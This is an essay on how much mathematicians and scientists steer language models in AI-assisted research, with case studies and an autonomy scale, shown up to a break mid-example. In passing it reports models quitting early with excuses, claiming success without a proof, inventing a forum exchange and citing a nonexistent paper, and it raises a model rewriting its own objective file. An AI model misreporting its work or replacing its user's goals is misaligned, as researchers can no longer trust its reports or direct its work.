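# Who holds the research goal when scientists work with AI models

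## What does it mean for people to hold the research objective?

Since 2025, mathematicians, computer scientists and physicists have published results in which a language model supplied essential steps of the argument. Most of these models are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Typically, a person gives the model a question, and the model works on it for minutes or hours, returns an answer and stops. The person reads the answer and decides what to do next. A project can take dozens of such runs, linked by a persistent research objective, the aim that determines what to try next and when to give up. In many of the published cases, the person held this objective throughout.

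One question is how much research value this arrangement yields once we subtract the hours people spend choosing questions, reading bad answers and checking good ones. The other is whether software that also selects the problems would choose worthwhile ones, and whether a solved problem is worth as much if no person was pursuing it.

AI safety researchers have their own reason to ask whether people set an AI system's aims, since the answer may affect what oversight the system needs. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) recommends that policymakers track how far AI agents (models that act through software tools) have moved from making operational decisions in service of human goals to choosing research directions themselves.

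### One project, four tasks

Suppose a mathematician studies how opinions spread. In her model, each of n people has exactly three friends and holds one of two opinions, red or blue. A person who disagrees with at least two of their friends may switch opinions, but only one person switches at a time. The mathematician wants to know the largest number of switches that can happen before no more are possible.

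The researcher could have asked about five friends, three opinions, or random networks. She chooses this version because a colleague needs the answer and because it looks difficult enough to be publishable but still feasible. Problem selection includes this choice and the later decision to drop the question if she isn't making progress.

Next she decomposes the question, splitting it into tasks that someone can attempt separately. She wants an upper bound (a proof that no network allows more than a certain number of switches) and a construction (a network in which that many switches occur). She also wants a small program that goes through every network of up to twelve people, to give her some numbers to guess from. She gives the model each task separately.

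Several runs return proofs of an upper bound. One shows that there can be at most 3n/2 switches. The argument is correct, because n people with three friends each make 3n/2 friendships, and every switch lowers the number of friendships between a red and a blue person by at least one. But any specialist would see this in a minute. Another run finds the smallest number of switches instead of the largest, and a third uses a theorem that does not appear in the paper it cites. She quickly rejects all of these and keeps a longer argument that seems to prove a bound lower than 3n/2. This filtering spares her from closely studying results that are wrong, trivial or already known.

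She still has to verify that the proof is correct and that it answers the question she asked. She reads it line by line and finds a case that the argument skips. She describes the gap to the model in a new run, and the model repairs it. She has a colleague read the whole proof, then writes the paper, and a referee reads the proof again.

The mathematician could hand part of the checking to a computer by having the model write a formal proof in Lean, a programming language in which every definition and inference has to be explicit. A program called the kernel accepts or rejects each step. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026) describes an example from plasma physics. Google's Gemini DeepThink wrote the original proof, Anthropic's Claude Code turned it into about 10,000 lines of Lean, and the kernel provided a guarantee of correctness that neither model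 could. The guarantee covers only the statement as written in the Lean file. A person still has to read that statement, because if the mathematician's file had "smallest" where she meant "largest", the kernel would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

### What happens in one run, and what is left of it

A bounded episode is one run of a model with a set task, a start and an end, after which the model keeps no goal of its own. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for programmers written for GPT-5.5, the model first produces a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), which it uses to break the task down and compare approaches. In the guide's example of a multi-step conversation, the user's messages and the model's answers carry over from one step to the next, but the system discards the reasoning. Unless programmers pass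 the reasoning back in, which OpenAI recommends while a model is using tools, later steps have no record of dead ends that the model explored but did not mention in its answer.

The physicist Alexandru Lupsasca timed a few such episodes for *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, a collection of case studies by Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025). He asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation that describes waves around a rotating black hole. After about five minutes, it wrongly answered that there were only trivial ones. He opened a new instance and first gave it an easier problem, the same equation in flat space with no black hole. The model solved it in ten and a half minutes. When he then repeated the original question word for word, it returned the correct symmetries after eighteen minutes.

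The solved warm-up now came before the question in the conversation because Lupsasca had put it there. Between the failure and the success, only he held the goal of finding those symmetries. Unlike our imagined mathematician, he had already derived them, so he knew at once that the first answer was wrong.

Models can do more when they run for longer. On an optimisation problem, GPT-5 Pro closed about half the gap between a known bound and the best possible one in under eighteen minutes. Bubeck and colleagues report that internal OpenAI models, which could reason for a few hours, derived the best possible bound from scratch. In these runs too, a person had posed the question.

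A model retains even less between separate conversations. Carbone (2025), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with Generative AI*, explains that a single chat is one context window, the text a model can consider at once. Because the model has no inherent memory between sessions, the mathematician has to start each new chat by supplying the updated results. In a post quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem*, engineers at Anthropic likewise wrote of software-writing agents that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before."

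A person's notebook fills part of this gap. Our mathematician writes down which constructions failed and pastes the list into the next session. Filling the rest takes judgment that the list doesn't contain. After the third failed construction, she begins to suspect that the true maximum is lower than she thought, so she stops asking for slow networks and asks for a better upper bound instead.

### Letting software carry the aim

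A scaffold, which engineers often call a harness, is software around a model that gives it memory, tools and further instructions, so that work continues without a person prompting each step. The memory can be as simple as a directory of files that persists between sessions, as in Anthropic's *Memory tool*, where Claude can create, read, change and delete the files. Anthropic's *Core concepts* describes the company's product for scientists, in which a user can write project instructions that Claude reads at the start of every session.

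Mishra-Sharma (2026), in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, shows how much a researcher can do with plain files. He wanted a new version of a program that cosmologists use to predict the statistical pattern of the afterglow of the Big Bang, and it had to agree with CLASS, an established program, to within 0.1%. He worked out a plan with Claude and stored it in an instruction file. A second file served as lab notes and recorded the current status, finished tasks, and failed approaches with the reasons they failed, so that later sessions wouldn't repeat them. Models sometimes stop early with an excuse, so he also describes a loop that sends the agent back to work whenever it reports that it has finished, up to twenty times in his example.

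Claude worked for a few days, and its results came within one percent of CLASS's on the main outputs, though they were not acceptably accurate in every regime. Mishra-Sharma, who is not a specialist in such programs, checked its progress from his phone.

The aim here could be written in a file because it included a numerical target. Mishra-Sharma states that this kind of work depends on the agent having some way to tell whether it is making progress, such as a reference program or a set of tests. "Match CLASS to 0.1%" meets that condition, but nobody would know what test to write for "Find out something worth knowing about how opinions spread."

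People often share the work with mathematical scaffolds. *Bolzano* (Balko, Grebík and colleagues, 2026) applies an open-source system of the same name to eight research problems. In each round, several prover agents look for proofs and counterexamples, and a verifier agent checks them and decides what goes into the record. Three files persist from round to round: notes with insights and failed approaches, a file of detailed proofs, and a short status report for the researcher. The researcher may step in between rounds. On one problem in complexity theory, the first four rounds gave a flawed proof. The files had kept the construction, and an expert told the system to drop its case analysis and try a different strategy. Four more rounds produced a mostly complete proof.

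A scaffold also has to supply different things over time. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that a scaffold encodes assumptions about what the model cannot do on its own, and that these become outdated as models improve. In its example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks too early as it neared the limit of its context window, so engineers had to build in resets.

### Person, scaffold or model

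A person, a scaffold or the model itself can hold the research objective. A rough way to tell which is to suppose that the person leaves for a month. If she held the objective, the current run ends and nothing further happens. If a scaffold holds it, the work continues until it meets the condition in the file or reaches a limit. For the model itself to hold the objective, a fresh session with an empty folder would have to take up the project again or move on to a question of the model's own. Mishra-Sharma's project and Bolzano both relied on files for memory.

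Who chose an aim is a separate question from where it is stored. Claude was able to edit Mishra-Sharma's instruction file as it worked. If it had replaced the accuracy target with another goal, the scaffold would still have held the aim, but the aim would no longer have been his. Software seems more likely to gain its own research programme this way, with a model writing an objective and a file keeping it, than through a model that remembers everything unaided. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) considers where such a programme might lead: an AI that pursues what it finds interesting could develop a separate strand of "AI mathematics", which people may already know or may not care about.

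### The Aletheia scale

Claims that an AI "solved" something rarely make clear how much of the work people did. Feng, Trinh and colleagues, who built Google DeepMind's mathematics agent Aletheia, proposed a scale for this in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026). One part of Aletheia generates a solution, another checks it for errors and a third revises it, until the solution passes the check or the attempts reach a preset limit. The scale has two axes, the first of which is autonomy. It has three levels, and the imagined project could fall at any of them.

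| Level | Who produced the core mathematics | Made-up example |
|---|---|---|
| H, primarily human | People. The AI's part is minor, such as literature search or routine proofs | She proves the upper bound and finds the slow network. The model writes the program for small cases. |
| C, collaboration | Both, each in an essential way | The model finds the slow network. She proves that no network allows more switches. |
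| A, essentially autonomous | The AI, without essential human intervention | She pastes in the question. The model returns both halves, and she corrects small slips and writes the paper. |

The second axis is mathematical significance. Level 0 is a result of negligible novelty, such as an olympiad problem or an exercise for a doctoral student. Level 1 is a new result too slight for a professional paper, and level 2 is publishable in a respectable journal. Level 3 is a major advance worthy of the top five general mathematics journals, and level 4 is a landmark comparable to the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The axes are independent. If a model finds the 3n/2 bound unaided, the result is A0, while an unaided exact answer to the whole question might be A2. Feng and colleagues insist that only experts in the field can judge significance, even where a computer can confirm correctness. In March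 2026 they placed none of their own results above level 2, and they rated their autonomous solutions to open questions from the mathematician Paul Erdős at 0 or 1.

In all three rows of the table, the mathematician chose the question, but the scale does not count that. Feng and colleagues rate a paper on eigenweights (certain constants in arithmetic geometry) as A2, the highest level of autonomy, and say that the human contribution was only in the exposition, "aside from posing the original questions". Their record of the exchange shows that a person held the objective throughout, asking about one family of cases, then a second, then a third.

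Researchers outside Google DeepMind have applied the scale a little more loosely. Balko and colleagues class five of their eight results as A, including one in game theory that Bolzano proved after a researcher had pointed out the direction of the proof. That result would not count as autonomous on a strict reading, which requires that people give the model the problem but no mathematical help. Balko and colleagues also concede that selecting the right problem is "a nontrivial human input".

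Other scales treat the choice of problem differently. In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to research with AI agents, a researcher brings the question and a plan even at the highest level, and keeps adjusting priorities while the agent works. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a level 4 system generates hypotheses and subsidiary questions within a broad domain that people define, and only a level 5 system identifies important problems for itself. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on building a language model with AI help, also reserves level 5 for systems that set their own goals, which it calls "autonomous objective formation". The team rated the autonomy of AI in its own development work between levels 2 and 4, depending on the task, and included level 5 only as a reference point. The eigenweights paper is rated A on the Aletheia scale, but it would fall short of level 5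 on both of the last two scales because people posed its questions.

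## What did models and authors each contribute to the first published papers?

Most of the early first-person accounts date from the last four months of 2025 and describe work with some version of GPT-5. They are unusually specific because the authors quote their prompts, say how long the answers took and often link to whole conversations. A reader can therefore see fairly precisely which steps of a proof came from the model and which from the people.

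### A missing function in a quantum proof

In September 2025, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist in Austin, announced his first paper in which an AI had supplied a key technical step of the main proof (Aaronson 2025, *The QMA Singularity*). He wrote the paper with Freek Witteveen of CWI, a research centre in Amsterdam. It concerns QMA (Quantum Merlin Arthur), a class of yes-or-no problems. Merlin, who can compute anything, sends Arthur a quantum state as evidence that the answer is yes, and Arthur checks it on a quantum computer. If the answer is yes, some state makes Arthur accept with probability at least 2/3, and if it is no, every state leaves that probability at 1/3 or below.

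The 2/3 is only a convention, because Arthur can repeat his check in clever ways and push the number very close to 1. Whether he can reach exactly 1 is a long-standing open question. Aaronson showed in 2008 that nobody can prove that he can by treating Arthur's procedure as a black box. In June 2025, Witteveen and Stacey Jeffery found a black-box method that cuts the chance of rejecting good evidence to about 1/exp(exp(n)), where n is the size of the problem. After Witteveen gave a talk about it in August, Aaronson asked him whether a better method could add a third exponential. About a week later they had a proof that none could.

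In the proof, Arthur holds a device that rotates a quantum bit by an unknown angle θ, and he has to decide whether θ lies in a wide range of angles (yes) or outside it (no). At each angle, Merlin's best chance of convincing him is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix E(θ) with N rows, where N is roughly 2ⁿ. If Arthur almost never rejected good evidence, this eigenvalue would stay extremely close to 1 across the whole yes range but still have to drop to 1/3 or less at the no angles. The authors needed a limit on how close to 1 it could stay. Every entry of E(θ) is a low-degree polynomial in cos θ and sin θ, and such a polynomial can't remain almost constant over a long range and then change sharply. But the largest eigenvalue of a matrix of polynomials is not generally a polynomial itself.

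Aaronson put this problem to GPT-5 Thinking. After five minutes it gave a confident and plausible answer that he could see was wrong. He told it how he knew, got a better attempt, and went on like this for a few rounds. Within half an hour, the model had suggested looking at this function:

Tr[(I − E(θ))⁻¹] = Σ 1/(1 − λᵢ(θ))

On the left, I is the identity matrix and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. The sum on the right has one term for each of the N eigenvalues λᵢ. If the largest eigenvalue is within δ of 1, its term alone is at least 1/δ, which is large when δ is small. If every eigenvalue is at most 1/3, no term exceeds 3/2, so the whole sum is at most 3N/2. The size of the sum therefore shows whether the largest eigenvalue is close to 1, the event the authors cared about. The sum is also a ratio of two polynomials in cos θ and sin θ whose degree they could bound. A known theorem limits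 how much such a ratio can grow between one interval of angles and another, and the limit is roughly exponential in the degree. The degree is itself exponential in n, so 1/δ can be at most doubly exponential, which Jeffery and Witteveen's method already achieves.

Aaronson was "pretty sure" that he and Witteveen could have solved this subproblem alone, given "a week or two" to try ideas and search the literature. They had already chosen the question and the approach, and reduced the remaining problem to a statement about one matrix. They also checked the suggestion without AI.

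The function turned out to be less original than it first seemed. Readers of the blog pointed out that specialists in random matrices use close relatives of it, and one reader, Sasho Nikolov, noted that Batson, Spielman and Srivastava had used the same expression to control how near an eigenvalue comes to 1. Aaronson agreed that it "should have" been obvious, but added that an AI able to fill in such insights still speeds up discovery. Another reader, Phillip Harris, asked whether GPT-5 had overcomplicated things, and proposed the determinant det(I − E(θ)) instead. This is the product of the factors 1 − λᵢ(θ), so it is at most δ at the yes angles and at least (2/3)^N at a no angle. Because it is a polynomial rather than a ratio, a textbook bound suffices and a single no angle is enough. GPT-5 got the authors to a proof sooner, but the revised paper by Aaronson, Harris and Witteveen (2025),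 *Limits to black-box amplification in QMA*, uses the determinant and mentions GPT-5's function only in a note on the use of AI.

### Three evenings on Nesterov's method

Ernest Ryu, a mathematician at UCLA, worked on a much older question about gradient descent, in which a computer minimises a function by repeatedly stepping downhill. In 1983 Yurii Nesterov published a faster version with momentum, in which each step starts from a point slightly ahead in the direction of the previous move. For smooth convex functions (bowls without separate dips), the height of the current point above the minimum shrinks at least as fast as 1/k² after k steps. This guarantee covers only height, so if the bottom of the bowl is flat, the points could in principle keep moving across it forever. Jang and Ryu (2025) proved in *Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method* that the points always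 converge to a single point, which had been an open question for 42 years.

Researchers often study Nesterov's method through a differential equation in which a parameter r sets the strength of friction. They had already proved convergence for r greater than 3, both for the equation and for the corresponding algorithms. Nesterov's original method is the borderline case, r = 3, where the older estimates fail. Ryu and others had worked on the question years before without success. According to OpenAI, Ryu picked a version that earlier attempts had failed to solve but that looked simple enough that a short proof might exist.

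OpenAI's *How GPT‑5 helped mathematician Ernest Ryu solve a 40-year-old open problem* (2025) reports that Ryu worked for about twelve hours over three days and tried nearly a dozen approaches before one worked. Even the successful approach began with a proposal from GPT-5 for restructuring the equations that was incorrect as written. Ryu recognised a useful structural feature in it, developed that feature on his own, and then asked the model narrow questions to test whether a proof could be built on it.

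He steered the model largely by quickly abandoning ideas that looked like dead ends, and he asked for more when one looked promising. Errors tended to accumulate in long chats, so he carried results into new ones, where checking worked better, and finally went through every detail himself. *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), a benchmark study that retells the episode, reports that Jang and Ryu first gave the model a known proof for the continuous-time equation, together with the theorem they wanted for the algorithm. The model was extending an existing argument, and the authors kept a growing collection of facts that had passed their checks.

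Ryu credits GPT-5 with several of the key steps, though it could not assemble them into a complete proof. Most of its ideas were existing tools from neighbouring fields that he might not have come across. He estimates that the proof could have taken weeks of focused work without GPT-5, but says he would have given up after three hard days. The steady supply of new ideas kept him going. Ryu held the research goal throughout, but the model's speed seems to have affected how long he was willing to pursue it. He has since co-written AutoOPT (Kim, Ryu and Das Gupta, 2026), a system that needs less steering and automates much of the path from numerical design to formal proof.

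### Two bounds that would not meet

*Solving a Research Problem in Mathematical Statistics with AI Assistance* (Dobriban, 2025) describes a slower collaboration. Edgar Dobriban, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, had begun working on the problem in 2021 and published partial results with Chao in 2023.

Suppose a statistician wants to use a sample to estimate the height of a population's density curve at one point, which measures how common values near that point are. Something has shifted the data slightly, by an average distance of at most ε. The problem is to find how large an error even the best method must make in the worst case. An upper bound comes from proving that a particular method's error never exceeds a certain size. A lower bound comes from finding two populations that the shifts could make indistinguishable. The problem is solved when the two bounds match up to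 constant factors.

Their upper and lower bounds did not match. In the simplest case, with one-dimensional data and a density with bounded slope, the part of the squared error due to the shifts lay between ε^(4/3) and ε^(2/3). For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is between 0.002 and 0.046. They could not tell which of the two bounds needed improving, and simulations helped little.

In October 2025 Dobriban pasted the theorem and its proof into GPT-5 Pro with short requests such as "Can you come up with a better upper bound?" In another prompt, he asked the model to improve either bound until the two met. Each answer took from a few minutes to 25 minutes. He checked the output by hand, explained any mistake he found, and continued the conversation.

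The human proof of the upper bound used a standard method that averages the data in a window of width h around the point of interest. It treated every shifted observation as if it sat where the window's weighting function was steepest, which gave an error of order ε/h². GPT-5 suggested following each observation along a straight line from its old position to its new one and adding up the slopes along the way. Far from the window the slope is nearly zero, so the total is smaller, of order ε/h^(3/2) in this case. The estimator stays the same, but the new proof gives a smaller bound on its error than the authors had been able to prove.

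For the lower bound, the authors took a smooth density, added a small bump, and asked how far the data would have to move to hide it. A lemma in the draft had the squared distance growing in proportion to the bump's height. GPT-5 pointed out that for small bumps it grows with the square of the height. Shifts of a given size can therefore hide a much taller bump than the draft allowed, so the unavoidable error is larger. To prove this, the model used the Benamou–Brenier formula, which Dobriban had not been familiar with. The formula measures the distance between two distributions by the effort needed to make one flow into the other. Neither of the old bounds had been right, and the new ones met at ε^(4/5), or about 0.025 in the example.

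Much of the remaining work was tedious. The model cited a book for the existence of a certain map, but the result there covered only ordinary Euclidean distance. Its next reference was too general to use, and Dobriban eventually found the right one, a 1996 paper. One step needed the density to stay bounded while the data moved, and repeated queries produced neither a proof nor a source. He had to sketch the argument himself before the model could complete it. When he reported an error, the model tended to return a longer and more complicated repair, and it almost always claimed success whether or not it had a proof. The project took hundreds of queries over a few weeks, and he estimates that it might have taken several months without the model. He expects specialists in optimal transport, the field that the new tools came from, to call them standard.

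### Four new theorems and two disappointments

The November 2025 collection by Bubeck and colleagues includes four new results in mathematics. The model's contribution to them varies widely.

Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke worked on a 1992 problem by Paul Erdős, which is to find the largest set of whole numbers up to N such that, for any two members a and b (including a = b), ab + 1 is divisible by the square of a prime. The numbers that leave remainder 7 on division by 25 have this property, and they make up 4% of all numbers. Erdős wanted to know whether any set could be larger. Wouter van Doorn had already observed in an online discussion that the case a = b alone caps the share at about 10.5%. Sawhney based his prompt on another participant's comment, and after 21 minutes GPT-5 Pro proposed the missing idea, that a single member with a remainder other than 7 or 18 severely restricts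 all the others. This lowers the cap to about 5.5%. The model's attempt to finish the proof from there contained numerous errors. Sawhney and Sellke finished it by treating even and odd numbers separately, which pushes the share below 4% whenever the set has a member with a remainder other than 7 or 18.

Christian Coester, of Oxford, studied a game in which an algorithm sees a series of convex regions one at a time and has to move into each before it sees the next. The aim is to minimize the ratio between the distance it travels and the shortest distance possible with the whole series known in advance. In response to one short prompt, GPT-5 showed that an obvious strategy can do arbitrarily badly, though one argument in its proof was wrong and had to be replaced, which was easy. Coester also wanted a better lower bound on the ratio for any strategy. The main idea was his: a line that rotates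 around a point and switches to another when the algorithm strays. Early prompts failed because GPT-5 missed the benefit of continuous rotation. Later it suggested a small tolerance that stopped the switching from stalling, and it extended the result to many dimensions by cutting the space into planes. Together they raised the known lower bound in high dimensions from √d to roughly 1.11√d, where d is the number of dimensions.

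The other two results needed much less mathematical help. Sébastien Bubeck, Sellke and Steven Yin ran GPT-5 inside a scaffold built for mathematical research and gave it a conjecture about trees (networks without loops) that Bubeck had worked on in 2013. The conjecture relates how often three small shapes, a star, a path and a Y, can occur inside a tree. They first asked the model to prove a related, known inequality. Then, with that proof in context, they asked it to settle the conjecture, and it did. People rejected a few incorrect proofs and edited the correct ones for clarity.

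They also gave the scaffold an open problem from a 2012 conference, which was to work out a hidden property of a network from a single snapshot. The network grows one node at a time, and each node has an unlabelled attractiveness of either 1 or w, which influences where new nodes attach. The task is to recover w. GPT-5 decided on its own to count the leaves, the nodes with only one connection. It proved that their share approaches 3(w+1)²/(2(w+2)(2w+1)). This value rises steadily from 2/3 when w = 1 towards 3/4 as w grows, so the share determines w. In a similar model, the same count would give no information. The original problem also included how quickly the estimate becomes accurate. The authors believe their approach could answer this but did not prove it.

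In the table, the columns are the four tasks that people performed in the imagined project on opinions.

| Project | Problem selection | Decomposition | Filtering | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMA | Aaronson, after Witteveen's talk | The authors isolated the question about eigenvalues | Aaronson | The authors, by hand |
| Nesterov's method | Ryu | Ryu, who turned a flawed idea into narrow questions | Ryu | Ryu, after first checks in fresh chats |
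| Shifted data | Dobriban and Chao | The authors separated the bounds; GPT-5 located a weak lemma | Dobriban | Dobriban, with GPT-5 listing possible errors |
| Erdős problem | Sawhney and Sellke, from a public list | Online commenters and Sawhney; GPT-5 added the key restriction | The authors | The authors |
| Convex regions | Coester | Coester; GPT-5 made the split into planes | Coester | Coester |
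| Shapes in trees | Bubeck, Sellke and Yin | People set the order of the two inequalities; GPT-5 did the rest | The authors rejected incorrect proofs | The authors |
| Growing network | Bubeck, Sellke and Yin, from a conference list | GPT-5 | The authors, when they asked for missing details | The authors, who also filled gaps |

The first column contains only people, and people were responsible for every final check. The cases differ in who broke down the problem. In the last two, the model received a finished question and worked out its own approach, so they come close to what the Aletheia scale calls "essentially autonomous". The other five are collaborations in which a person broke down the problem or repaired the argument at several points.

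Bubeck and colleagues also include cases that went less well. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 about a problem on error-correcting codes that had interested one of them for about a decade. At first it gave a series of faulty arguments for a wrong answer, and claimed that one of the two had asked the question on a public forum and received that answer. After they challenged it, it produced an elegant and correct proof of a lower bound, and they found a matching construction on their own. Neither expert recognized the result as known until they learned that Noga Alon had published the same exact answer nearly three years earlier, with a proof identical to GPT-5's. GPT-5 Pro named Alon's paper in a fresh query.

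Fields medalist Timothy Gowers reported that no model had yet made a decisive contribution to his research, though GPT-5 had been useful on small, well-defined questions. In 22 seconds it proved a statement about a family of functions using a lemma he had not heard of, which he thinks saved him one to three hours. It also found flaws in several of his constructions within seconds. Its answers did not help with a more open-ended question about whether certain tests for randomness force a network to contain a large group of mutually connected nodes. It did worse with sketchy ideas, when it would reply that they worked and supply details that failed when checked.

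Gowers's rule is that he should be a co-author on a student's paper if he has to struggle with the problem and finds something beyond standard expertise, but not if he has a helpful idea during a conversation because he happens to know the area. Neither Aaronson's function nor Dobriban's flow formula would make GPT-5 a co-author under this rule, since experts in the right field already knew both. The proof about trees is a stronger case for co-authorship. It uses an algebraic identity that the authors call somewhat miraculous, and the proof had no obvious precedent in the earlier papers.

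### What the accounts leave open

Readers can check the proofs instead of trusting the authors about the mathematics. In many cases they can also open the transcript and confirm that the model produced a particular step. The accounts are good evidence that a model could do these things at least once with an expert using it, but much weaker evidence of how often this works or how much time it saves.

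Failures mostly go unpublished. Before their success with trees, Bubeck, Sellke and Yin had tried the same scaffold on "a few Erdős problems" and solved none of them. They mention this in one sentence and don't say how many problems they tried, though they do say that the network question was the first they took from its conference list. In a comment on Aaronson's post, Sam Hopkins described similar exchanges, with several rounds of correction and improvement, but most of his ended in arguments with hidden bugs that took a long time to find. If his experience is typical, the average benefit could be small even though every published success is genuine.

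Many of the authors also had a stake in the outcome. Seven of the GPT-5 collection's fourteen authors list OpenAI as an affiliation, and at least one of those seven worked on each of the four new theorems except Coester's. The fullest account of Ryu's three evenings is on OpenAI's website. People with an interest in the product therefore decided which cases to include. That doesn't make the reports false, and Bubeck and colleagues describe plenty of errors. In Scientific American's *What Does GPT-5 Have to Say about Black Holes, Math Puzzles*, the computer scientist Prithviraj Ammanabrolu, who had no part in the work, called the collection a series of case studies rather than a scientific paper. He said it doesn't give enough detail for others to repeat the experiments or compare them with different approaches. Bubeck and colleagues concede that results can depend on the fine details of a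 prompt and may be hard to reproduce.

The estimates of time saved are guesses by the people who did the work. Aaronson compared half an hour with the model to a week or two without it, Ryu compared twelve hours to weeks, and Dobriban compared a few weeks to several months. Such estimates can be badly wrong. The physicist Brian Spears, who used GPT-5 to build a simplified model of nuclear fusion, estimated that six hours had replaced six person-months and called this a compression of about 1,000. At 160 working hours a month, the correct factor is 160. His estimate also assumes that he would otherwise have hired two postdocs for the job, which he might not have done.

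Nobody repeated any of these projects without the model. Harris's determinant allows a rough comparison, because a person found something better than GPT-5's function soon after the post appeared, but he had already seen that function. Nesterov's method allows a closer comparison. *The Iterates of Nesterov's Accelerated Algorithm Converge in The Critical Regimes* (2025), by a different group, proved convergence in the same month as Jang and Ryu, and for a broader family of algorithms. The groups were not fully independent, because the other group had privately told Jang and Ryu about a lemma. Still, the other group's proof makes the model's benefit harder to judge. Ryu would have given up without the model, but it may have made very little difference to everyone else who wanted to know whether Nesterov's points converge.

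## How much splitting and steering do people still do?

In most of the 2025 papers, a person broke the problem into parts and steered the model from one attempt to the next. By the spring of 2026, an amateur could paste an open problem into a newer model and receive a correct proof without any steering. The cases in between show which tasks people stopped doing. But the problems also differ in difficulty and in how well they suit a language model, so less steering doesn't always mean the model had improved.

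### Six subproblems set by people

Researchers at Tsinghua University, who built a scaffold called AI Mathematician (AIM), did the heaviest steering. One AIM agent proposes conjectures and proofs, several verifiers check them independently, and another agent corrects the errors. AIM saves a proof for later rounds only if every verifier accepts it. Of four research problems, AIM solved two alone and produced the main proof for a third, but it left a large gap in the fourth. In *AI Mathematician as a Partner in Advancing Mathematical Discovery*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe how they helped AIM close it.

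The unfinished problem belongs to homogenization theory, which studies materials with a fine internal structure. An example is a block of rubber containing a regular grid of tiny pockets, each filled with an incompressible fluid. When the grid spacing, ε, is very small, the block should behave almost like a uniform material. The task was to find the equation for this uniform material and to prove how quickly the solution for the original block approaches the solution for the uniform one as ε shrinks. The final proof shows that the two solutions differ by at most a constant times √ε, so making the grid a hundred times finer makes this bound ten times smaller.

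Liu and colleagues divided the work into six subproblems and did two by hand. These were a two-scale expansion of the equations, which they call relatively straightforward for a person, and the derivation of the equation for the uniform material. AIM had made various symbolic errors in the expansion and had failed to build the geometry of the pockets into the equations. It did better on some parts that the researchers rated as hard. For example, it chose a suitable theorem to show that the limiting equation has exactly one solution, and people only had to refine the details.

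The error bound took the most steering. AIM's own formula for the error was inaccurate, so the researchers gave it a better one. One of AIM's proofs looked convincing but relied on an unproved property of the equations for a single cell of the grid. An expert suspected the property was true and asked AIM to prove it, but AIM failed. The expert then suggested several mathematical tools without knowing whether any would work, and AIM found a proof using one of them, Schauder theory. Liu and colleagues write that the expert had supplied only definitions. But the prompts they print also contain several lemmas about closely related equations, so a person seems to have split up this step too.

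The researchers say they deliberately kept their interventions to a minimum, and AIM wrote a substantial part of the proof, which runs to nearly seventeen pages. They still recommend that human experts formulate the problem and break down the proof strategy.

### A paper that labels its paragraphs

*Extremal descendant integrals on moduli spaces of curves* (Schmitt, 2025) presents a theorem whose main proof came from a model that had received no help. For curves of genus g (roughly, the number of holes) with n marked points, geometers assign a positive number to every list of n non-negative whole numbers that add up to 3g − 3 + n. Johannes Schmitt, who studies the geometry of curves at ETH Zürich, asked which list gives the largest number and which gives the smallest.

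For g = 0 and n = 6, the entries must add up to 3. The list (3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) gives 1, (2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) gives 3, and (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) gives 6, so the value grows as the entries become more equal. A simple formula explains this when g = 0, but no such formula exists for larger g.

Schmitt thought of the question at a hackathon, where he needed a toy problem for OpenEvolve, a program that evolves better and better solutions to a task. While setting up the experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 pointed out the pattern in its first calculations and noted in a configuration file that spreading out the entries tends to give larger values. So Schmitt chose the question and the model made an early guess at the answer, though he calls the guess a natural one. After several colleagues confirmed that the question was open, he submitted it to IMProofBench, which tests models on research-level problems.

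Several models proved only the case g = 0, some claimed false counterexamples, and at least one cited a paper that doesn't exist. But multiple runs of OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro found the same correct strategy. The newer GPT-5.1 failed in its only run.

The proof fixes all but two entries, which add up to some number q. Let S(t) be the value when one of them is t and the other is q − t. Swapping the two marked points changes nothing, so the sequence S(0), …, S(q) reads the same in both directions. A known inequality also gives S(t)² ≥ S(t − 1) · S(t + 1), so the ratio of each value to the one before it never increases. A positive sequence with both properties must rise towards the middle and then fall, as 1, 3, 3, 1 does in the example above. If two entries differ by at least 2, moving one unit from the larger to the smaller therefore never lowers the value. Repeating this step leads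 to a list whose entries differ by at most 1, and that list gives the maximum.

Schmitt uses colours and margin bars to distinguish human-written passages from AI-written ones, and he links to many of the conversations. GPT-5's proof of the maximum and Gemini 3 Pro's proof of the minimum appear with only a few corrections. He also added a second proof, which he split in two because Lean's library doesn't yet contain the geometry. He wrote the geometric half himself, and Claude Code and GPT-5.2 formalized the other half in about a day. Schmitt had never used Lean and edited none of the code, but he managed the order of the work and stepped in when progress stalled.

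The labels show who wrote the words, but someone else may have done the research. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* raises the question of who writes the prompt and who selects and corrects the output. Schmitt took the printed proof from one successful run in a test that had also produced false counterexamples. He explains this in an appendix, but a reader who looked only at the colours would miss it. He considers the theorem borderline for publication, which puts its significance somewhere between levels 1 and 2 on the Aletheia scale, although the proof was autonomous.

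### Knuth's cycles

*Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026) provides better evidence of what a model can do alone. It describes a problem that came up while the computer scientist Donald Knuth was writing a future volume of his textbook series *The Art of Computer Programming*, and that had occupied him for several weeks. In February 2026, his friend Filip Stappers gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.6, which found a solution for all odd cases in about an hour.

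The problem starts with m³ points labelled ijk, where each coordinate runs from 0 to m − 1. From each point, one-way arrows lead to the three points reached by adding 1 to i, j or k, with m − 1 wrapping round to 0. The task is to sort the arrows into three round trips that each visit every point exactly once. For m = 3, there are 27 points and 81 arrows, so each trip uses 27 arrows. Knuth had solved this case and Stappers had found solutions for every m from 4 to 16, but they wanted a general rule.

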